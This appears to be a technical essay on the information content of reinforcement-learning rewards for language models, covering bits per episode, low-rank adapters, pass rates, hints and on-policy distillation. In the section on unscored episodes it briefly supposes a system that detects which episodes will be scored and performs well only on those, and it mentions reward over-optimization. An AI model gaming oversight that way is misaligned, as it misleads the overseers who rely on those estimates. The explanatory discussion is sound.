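The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He notes that a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit and that episodes are long. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per competition problem. Ord guesses a million tokens for each agent task that would take a person about an hour and a half.

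Ord's remaining premise concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each token of existing text. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Taking into account how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and also using the preceding text reduces it to about 3. So pretraining offers roughly 3 bits per token, compared with at most one bit per 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens in reinforcement learning on long tasks. Ord summarizes the reduction as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

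These are upper limits, and a model probably learns much less than 3 bits per token. Ord checks that figure against the size of GPT-4, which he estimates at about $10^{12}$ parameters trained on $10^{13}$ tokens. At about 30 bits of storage per parameter, that gives 3 bits per token. But in experiments on synthetic data, networks retained only about 2 bits per parameter, which would give 0.2 bits per token. The gap between the two kinds of training would then be about 15 times smaller, though still a factor of thousands at least.

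Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and others at that company, derives the one-bit limit for the policy gradient. The update from one episode is $G = A\,S$, where $A$ is the credit and $S$ is the gradient of the episode's log-probability. The learner can calculate $S$ from what it wrote, without knowing the reward. Everything that the update reveals about the unknown reward function $R$ therefore comes through $A$, and

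$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A).$$

If the credit can take only two values, this is at most one bit, however many parameters the model has.

In one of the article's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger project, trained on 5.3 million episodes, so its rewards contained at most about 0.7 megabytes. Pretraining on $10^{13}$ tokens at 3 bits each would provide nearly 4 terabytes.

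### The pass rate

A reward carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a question has 1,024 equally likely answers. The correct label carries 10 bits. A guess is right once in 1,024 tries, so the average information in the verdict is

$$\frac{1}{1024}\times 10 \;+\; \frac{1023}{1024}\times 0.0014 \;\approx\; 0.011 \text{ bits},$$

about 900 times less. The rare verdict "right" carries all 10 bits, but "wrong" only removes one candidate out of 1,024.

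| Pass rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | 5,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 | 680 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 88 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 12 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 99 in 100 | 0.081 | 12 |

If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes a similar amount of computation, as the usual scaling laws suggest, a learner that starts from nothing spends most of its training in the top rows. This is a good reason to pretrain a model before using reinforcement learning. It may also help explain why programs that learn games by playing against themselves succeed, since an equally strong opponent keeps the win rate near one half.

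The last row matters because, as Ord notes, many practical uses need success rates above 99%, and a model close to that level gets little information from each further attempt. The 320,000 bits in the mathematics experiment are an upper limit. With a pass rate of 10% throughout, the figure would have been about 150,000.

### Can a verdict be more informative than the answer?

Some versions of the argument include the concession that a reward carries more information than a label when the pass rate is above one half. The claim comes from plotting $-\log_2 p$ for labels and the entropy of the verdict for rewards against the pass rate $p$. The curves cross at one half. At a pass rate of 90%, the label appears to carry 0.15 bits and the reward 0.47.

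When each question has one correct answer, the verdict on a guess can't contain more information about the label than the label itself. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because the label and the guess together determine the verdict. It is a mistake to compare the two curves directly, since the label curve shows how surprising the label is when the model's favoured answer is correct, whereas the reward curve averages over right and wrong guesses.

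Take the eight planets again, and suppose a system guesses Venus, which has a 90% chance of being right, while the other seven planets share the remaining 10% equally:

| Bits of information | Venus is correct | Another planet is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 0.15 | 6.13 | 0.75 |
| "Right" or "wrong" | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |

When Venus is correct, the label and the verdict are equally informative, but when it isn't, the label also identifies the right planet. With only two possible answers, the two rows would be the same. A label is therefore at least as informative as a verdict, and its advantage shrinks as the number of plausible alternatives falls. The exception is a question with several correct answers, where a label that gives one of them doesn't show whether a different guess is also correct.

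### How small can the update be?

If rewards contain so little information, a model should be able to store what it learns from them in very few parameters. Researchers have tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ in the model and trains a small adapter $BA$ that it adds to $W$. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in $B$, which equals the number of rows in $A$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while training a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192.

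Thinking Machines compared adapters of various ranks with full training, choosing the best learning rate for each. In supervised learning on large data sets, low-rank adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even rank-1 adapters matched full training. A rank-1 adapter for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model in the 320,000-bit experiment has 3 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store about 19 times as much information as the rewards contained.

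The result fits the argument, but it would also fit if the model had needed to learn very little. Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 course project at Stanford, tried to separate these explanations by varying the amount of feedback. If information determines the rank that a model needs, then richer feedback should require a higher rank. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, which answered 37.5% of the test problems correctly before training, received one of three kinds of feedback:

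| Feedback | Rank 1 | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per episode | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| A score for each step | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| A score for each token, from a larger model | 42.7% | 42.0% |

The step-score row shows the best accuracy during training, because those runs later collapsed. Rank 1 was enough in every case, within the error of about five points from using only 100 test problems. Gernitis concludes that the prediction is false and that training stability matters more than information.

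That conclusion is too strong, because the runs were short. Each had 1,600 episodes of at most 1,536 tokens, or 2.5 million tokens in total. A rank-1 adapter for a model of this size has about a million parameters, which can store about 2 million bits. If the model learned one bit from each token's score, even the richest feedback would only just have filled the adapter. The first row is more revealing, because its 1,600 verdicts contained at most 200 bytes and accuracy still rose by more than 17 points.

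Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their adapter, TinyLoRA, multiplies a few trainable parameters by fixed random matrices and can share those parameters across the whole network. With 13 trainable parameters (26 bytes), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 91% on grade-school word problems after reinforcement learning, compared with 83% after supervised training. With 120, it reached 95% after reinforcement learning and 84% after supervised training.

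How much the model improved is less clear. The text gives its accuracy before training as 76%, but a table lists the same untrained model at 88.2%, which would make the gain only about three points. Results on harder problems are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion. The figures for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier study. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

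The model made 90,000 attempts at the word problems, so the rewards could have contained up to 90,000 bits. The finished update held 208 bits, so the limit on information from the rewards can't explain why it was so small. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and had to change only its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

A larger adapter can do worse. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter model scored 79.3% on hard mathematics problems with a rank-1 adapter, 73.1% with rank 64 and only 4.7% with rank 128. The paper attributes the collapse to unstable optimization. These are single runs under one training recipe, and Thinking Machines saw no collapse when it tuned the learning rate for each rank. Still, the rank that works in practice does not directly measure how much information the rewards supplied.

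### Few bits, but relevant ones

Critics of the argument reply that a reward's few bits concern what developers care about, whereas most of the information in text doesn't. Ord partly agrees, and gives the exact wording of a hastily written internet comment as an example of information that matters little. Lu and colleagues borrow an older example, in which news of losing all your money on the stock market carries the same number of bits as news of having whale steak for supper, if the two are equally probable.

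Suppose a model can solve a type of problem by one of two methods, and only one of them works. A 500-token demonstration might contain 500 bits, with one bit identifying the method and the rest describing phrasing. Supervised training doesn't separate the bit that matters from the others, so it trains the model to fit all 500. A reward depends only on the method, so over many attempts the effects of phrasing average out. Morris and colleagues propose that this is why supervised training did so much worse with tiny adapters, which have no room for irrelevant detail.

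This explains how a few bits can be enough, but not why they would be better than many. The demonstration also contains the bit about the method, and a learner with enough capacity and enough examples to separate method from phrasing could extract it without trial and error. The relevance of rewards matters most when the adapter is small or the model has already learned most of what it can from the text.

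A second objection comes from training a model on its own successes. Developers can let a model attempt many problems, keep the solutions that pass and train on them as if they were demonstrations. This gives the model a target for every token, so by the count of bits per token it should be far more effective than a policy gradient, but critics report that it is less effective.

The comparison shows that counting tokens is misleading, but it isn't evidence that rewards carry better information. Both methods use the same verdicts. The model wrote the solutions itself, so without the verdicts their tokens add no information about the task. *Iterative RandOpt* describes training on the model's own correct solutions as a policy gradient on positives only. On fresh attempts, this moves the model in the same average direction as a policy gradient without a baseline. It doesn't directly push the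 model away from failures, and it lacks the noise reduction a baseline provides. If the same solutions are reused for long, they also stop reflecting what the current model would write.

### What the episode contains besides its reward

When a model works alone on a mathematics problem, the only new information it gets is whether its answer was judged correct. An environment that responds to the model's actions can provide more. For example, a programming agent whose code fails may see an error message that identifies the faulty line. But the reward is zero whatever the message contains, and a policy gradient does not train the model to predict the message or retain it for later episodes.

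The 20-step lock shows how large the difference can be. Its combination contains 20 bits of information, but learning that 20 random attempts have failed provides only about 0.00003 bits. A learner that used the display could still find the combination within 21 attempts, because nearly all the information came from the display.

Lu and colleagues make the same point about DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen. The images contain a lot of information about how each game works, but the program mainly estimates the value of each action and leaves much of the rest unused. Thinking Machines notes that the limit of one bit per episode may apply only to policy gradients. An algorithm that learned to predict its observations could learn much more from each episode.

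Trying to retain everything also causes problems. A learner driven purely by curiosity can spend its time watching a television that shows random noise, because the images are always new, even though they are useless. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a learning target, a limited set of facts that is enough for a good policy, and seeking information about that.

### What follows from a ceiling on bits

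Because each episode provides a limited amount of information, learning takes a minimum number of episodes. A learner that receives only pass-or-fail rewards needs at least $\log_2 N$ episodes on average to identify one of $N$ equally likely possibilities. This bound can rule out fast learning but doesn't guarantee it. For the lock, the minimum is 20 episodes, but a learner without the display needs about 524,000.

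Chance widens the gap further. Suppose a clinic wants to know whether a new drug cures 60% of patients or 50%, and considers the two equally likely. Whether one patient recovers is almost a coin toss, so the result carries 0.99 bits. Most of that is luck, and the information about the drug is

$$H(0.55) - \tfrac12\big[H(0.6) + H(0.5)\big] \approx 0.007 \text{ bits},$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a result that has probability $p$ of being a cure. Although the clinic needs only one bit about the drug, it must treat well over a hundred patients to get close to certainty.

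The limit matters most when a model has to learn many unrelated things. Learning 10,000 arbitrary facts, each with 1,024 possible answers, takes 100,000 bits of information. Labels supply this in 10,000 examples, while guessing with pass-or-fail rewards would take about five million attempts, even if the model never repeated a wrong guess. Reinforcement learning from such rewards is therefore not a realistic replacement for pretraining as a way to learn encyclopedic facts.

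Ord suspects that the shortage of information will narrow the range of skills that models learn. Pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that their developers never had in mind, while reinforcement learning may produce great skill only at the tasks that developers chose. The bit count supports only part of this hypothesis, because the number of bits limits how many independent things a model can learn but not how widely each one applies. A habit such as checking an answer before giving it might take only a few bits to switch on and could help in every subject. Narrow training tasks could also produce narrow skills however much information each reward carried.

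In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimated from OpenAI's published results that developers must increase reinforcement learning computation 10,000-fold to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computation when it answers. Episodes that grow longer during training could explain part of this difference. If their length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the computation allows only 10 times as many steps. A constant shortage of bits can't explain the difference, because if every episode provided 1,000 times less information, training would need 1,000 times as much computation at every level of performance, and a further hundredfold increase would bring the same benefit as before.

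Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind Ord's estimate are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since. It adds that more reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks it could not do before, however long it was allowed to think.

Small updates also have an advantage. If a learner can describe its update in $b$ bits, and it trained on $n$ problems drawn at random, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its accuracy on new problems is below its training accuracy by no more than

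$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 208 bits, 7,500 problems and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives 10 percentage points. For 3 million parameters of 16 bits each, it gives more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the TinyLoRA design to get guarantees from a more refined version of this idea.

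None of this limits how good a learner can eventually become. Go programs have become far better than any human through reinforcement learning on games that end in a win or a loss. When such a program plays only against itself, every result follows from rules its programmers already knew, so the results would give no new information to a reasoner with unlimited computing power. The program still has to play the games because it has no quicker way to work out the consequences of the rules. Similarly, the verdict on a mathematical proof follows from axioms that the developers could write down in advance. In such tasks, rewards mainly save the learner computation, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

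## Getting more from each outcome

A learner gains little information from a predictable verdict, so developers can get more from each verdict by starting with a model that already succeeds sometimes or by choosing tasks whose results are hard to predict. They can also use episodes that nobody scored, or replace the verdict with more detailed feedback.

### What the base model has to supply

A base model that writes a correct proof once in 10,000 tries will need about 10,000 tries to produce a success that training can reinforce. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient,

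$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model and $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the usual penalty $\beta$ for moving away from it. If the best policy writes the proof almost every time, $C$ is about 10,000.

Foster and colleagues separate the number of responses that the model has to write from the number that someone has to score. The number to score need not depend on $C$. In their setting, a response's reward depends on $d$ known features, so a score for one response is also evidence about others, and about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ scores are enough. But any algorithm that finds responses by sampling from the model has to draw at least about

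$$\min\big(C,\; e^{R/\beta}\big)$$

of them, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. The second term appears because the penalty stops the best policy from raising any response's probability by more than that factor. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 22,000.

Common algorithms score every response they generate, so poor coverage increases both the number of responses and the number of scores needed. The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, generates many responses but requests scores for only a few. This helps most when a mathematician has to read each proof, because a weaker base model then requires more computing time but no more of the mathematician's time. The saving matters less if a program checks the answers, because scoring then takes little effort.

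Under further assumptions, a learner that explores one token at a time needs good coverage only of single tokens. This is far easier to achieve, as in the 20-question quiz.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If training can only reinforce what a model already writes occasionally, it may add no new abilities and merely make existing ones reliable. Researchers usually test this with pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. A problem that it solves with probability $p$ on each try counts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. In this invented test of two problems, training raises pass@1 and lowers pass@256:

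| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version. People found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model got right, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve, but that training on a stronger model's solutions can exceed that limit.

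*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from and divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts. "Finishing" is answering before reaching the length limit, and "reliability" is being right once finished. "Reach" is the trained model's successes on problems the starting model got wrong in all eight tries, minus the starting model's successes on problems the trained model got wrong in all eight. Finishing accounted for 82% of the change under tight length limits, and reliability accounted for most of it when the models had enough room. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the answers.

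A gain can also come from changing a small share of tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model whose accuracy on 120 competition problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% after training. They had the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This raised accuracy to 18.4%. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain by itself. In 256 tries, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Still, 4% of a typical response is about 250 tokens, and each one affects everything after it, so the change in ability may not be small.

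The best evidence for new abilities comes from experiments in which researchers control what the model learned beforehand. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) taught a small model to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, for example replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it for reaching a target letter within 256 tokens. Before this training, the model solved none of 32 problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 tries each. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems within 16 tries by combining rules into shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". Qwen3-4B, a much larger model, learned similar shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits and correctly applied one that its training had never required.

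The shortcuts were new, but these problems were hard because the step-by-step solution didn't fit within the length limit. With a higher limit, the original model might have solved some of them without shortcuts, and part of the gain might then count as finishing under Yang's method.

More reliable use of existing skills can look like a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a five-step problem in which training raises the success rate of each step from 30% to 70%, so the success rate of the whole solution rises from about 0.2% to 17%. One side of the dispute can call this an improvement in five existing skills, and the other can call it a newly solvable problem. Testing can't settle the matter, because a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

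The conflicting results partly come from different starting points. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range did not raise pass@128 on them. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 even on problems with 15 to 20. Skills transferred to a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, when that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1% or less. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school problems. After supervised fine-tuning, it only made existing successes more frequent.

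Reinforcement learning can thus combine skills that a model already has, but there is little evidence that it teaches new ones. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a model an unfamiliar arithmetic, using examples that worked forwards, backwards or both ways. During reinforcement learning, models that had seen only one method levelled off at 50% to 60% on harder problems. Those that had seen both reached at least 95% because they learned which method suited each problem, but no new method appeared. *OMEGA* (2025) also found accuracy near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. However, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model trained in stages fully solved a family of puzzles designed to require a new strategy. The models in these studies had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest systems.

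### Tasks of middling difficulty

The policy gradient for a success is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's pass rate on the task. It is largest when the model succeeds half the time. With GRPO, there is also a growing chance that a whole group of attempts has the same result, which gives no update at all:

| Pass rate | $p(1-p)$ | Chance that eight attempts all get the same result |
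|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 99% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 92% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 92% |

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, measured pass rates during training and kept only problems with middling rates. For a three-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 4.2 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. The filtered training also overtook GRPO in fewer than half as many updates, although the model had to attempt problems that the filter then discarded.

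Their theory is less convincing than their experiments. They present $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$ as a lower limit on how far the best policy lies from the current one. At a pass rate of one half with $\beta = 1$, the limit is 0.125, but their own formula for the distance gives 0.120, which is below that limit. With $\beta = 0.1$, the distance is greatest at a pass rate of about 10%. The case for a middle range of pass rates is sound, but one half is not a precise target.

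Filtering by pass rate also assumes that the checker works. If a faulty checker accepts half of all answers at random, the problem will always seem ideally difficult, although it teaches the model nothing.

Developers can also make easy problems harder. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that the answer to one supplies a number needed in the other. If a model solves each 80% of the time, it should solve the pair about 64% of the time. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on pairs solved 73.7% of three-problem chains, compared with 46.4% when trained on the original problems.

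### When every attempt fails

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that a four-billion-parameter model could solve fewer than half the problems in a common training set with 32 tries at each. They first tried rewarding the model for more varied output. Its choice of words became increasingly random, but it solved hardly any more of the hard problems.

Mixing in easier problems made things worse, probably because training then concentrated on problems the model could already solve. In the table, a problem with a 30% pass rate has a gradient about 200 times as large as one with a 0.1% pass rate.

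Qu and colleagues showed the model the beginning of a human-written solution and let it continue. On the lock, this is like revealing the first 10 buttons. The learner could find the last 10 in about 1,000 attempts, and then the first 10 without help in about 1,000 more, instead of needing a million for all 20. They trained the model on a mixture of problems with and without these openings, so that it would learn to solve problems without them. It solved 10% more of the hard training problems within 16 tries, and its first-try accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 48% to as much as 58%.

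*Beacon* (2026) adds an expert model's hint to the prompt, then removes it from the input when updating the model, so that the model learns to give the same response without the hint. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) protects against unhelpful hints by accepting an answer written with a hint only if it scores higher than every attempt at the same problem without one.

A few complete solutions may be enough to extend what a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave each model 256 tries at every problem to find the limits of what it could solve. Before each round of reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near those limits. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement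 learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Much of the improvement may come from the teacher's solutions rather than from reinforcement learning, since Yue and colleagues had already found that such solutions can extend what a model can do.

### Episodes that nobody scored

If a person's judgement costs ten times as much as running an episode, judging every episode makes training 11 times as expensive, while judging one in ten only doubles the cost. Christiano therefore proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the learner sees the reward for only some episodes but has to do well in all of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda that he co-wrote, presented it as a way to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't check in full.

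Unscored episodes still show how a task works, as the display on the lock did. They also show what the policy typically does, which makes the scored episodes more useful. Suppose a system runs $N$ episodes, people score $n$ of them chosen at random, and a model predicts a score $f_i$ for every episode. An unbiased estimate of the average reward is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\ \text{scored}} (r_j - f_j).$$

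This is the doubly robust estimator again, except that we randomly choose which episodes to score rather than which actions to take. If half of 100,000 episodes succeed and people score a random 1,000, the estimated success rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. A predictor that explains 80% of the variation in scores reduces the standard error to 0.7 points, which would otherwise require people to score about 4,800 episodes.

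The correction works even if the predictor is poor, but it requires the system to behave the same way whether or not anyone scores the episode. A system that could tell which episodes would be scored might do well only on those, and the estimate would be too high.

In *Efficient feedback*, an essay published on Arbital, Christiano had suggested training an evaluator to predict human ratings and training the main system on those predictions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) built a research agenda on a similar idea, and reward models now score most of the outputs when systems are trained on human preferences. In this sense, semi-supervised reinforcement learning has become standard practice under another name. But the usual method trains on the predictions without the correction term, which makes over-optimization possible.

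### A score for every token

In on-policy distillation, the learner writes a response and a stronger model, the teacher, calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. If $\pi$ is the learner and $\pi_T$ the teacher, token $y_t$ gets the credit

$$\ln \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. If the learner gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the credit is $-3.9$. If they agree, it is zero. A response of 5,000 tokens therefore receives 5,000 separate scores, even if the learner never solves the problem.

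Ordinary distillation trains the learner on text the teacher wrote. That text shows what to do in situations the teacher encounters, which may not include the learner's typical mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the teacher evaluates the learner's own text, including any mistakes.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on an eight-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's text. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours, about a tenth of the time. Pass@64 stayed at 90% with reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3% with distillation, a difference of one problem out of 30. The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher.

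More detailed feedback doesn't always work better. In the short experiment by Gernitis, a larger model's token scores improved accuracy less than simple verdicts did. Training a learner only to match its teacher's probabilities also doesn't reward it for surpassing the teacher, whereas a verdict can reward a solution to which the teacher would give a low probability.

### Criticism in words

A policy gradient does not use error messages, although a message that identifies one faulty line in a 1,000-line program can carry up to 10 bits of information. Developers therefore need another method to make use of that information.

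Developers can add the message to the prompt and let the model try again. If the second attempt passes, they can train the model on it with the message removed from the prompt, as *Beacon* does with hints. The model can also act as its own teacher. With the message in the prompt, it calculates new probabilities for the tokens of its failed attempt, and training moves the probabilities it gives without the message towards these.

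A language model can also learn from criticism without changing its parameters. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) had a model read records of its attempts, including any error messages, and rewrite the instructions in its prompt. This beat GRPO by up to about 20 percentage points, with as few as one thirty-fifth of the attempts. The model can add a rule such as "check the units" to its prompt after a single failure, whereas learning it by policy gradient may take many episodes. Prompts are less suitable for skills that take thousands of examples to acquire.

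A compiler's message about a missing bracket is almost always right, but a person or model that criticises an essay may be wrong, and a learner can follow bad advice as readily as good. Developers can guard against bad advice about a program by running the tests again after a revision, but for an essay they may have only the critic's opinion.

### Where the extra information comes from

Some of these methods bring in information about the task, while others make better use of verdicts that developers could already collect:

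| Method | Does it add information about the task? | What developers have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Better base model | Yes, from its earlier training data | That the data taught the necessary skills |
| Tasks of middling difficulty | No, but each verdict is less predictable | The checker, especially on problems with mixed results |
| Hints and worked solutions | Yes | Whoever wrote them |
| Predicted scores for unscored episodes | No, beyond what the predictor learned elsewhere | The predictor, unless random checks correct it |
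| A teacher's token probabilities | Yes, if the teacher knows more | The teacher's judgement of text it would not have written |
| Error messages | Yes | The program that produces them |
| Written criticism | Yes, if the critic is right | The critic |

A source that provides more information per episode can also pass on its mistakes faster. If a teacher prefers a flawed method, a learner that matches the teacher's probabilities will pick up that preference from every response it writes, including those that reach the right answer.
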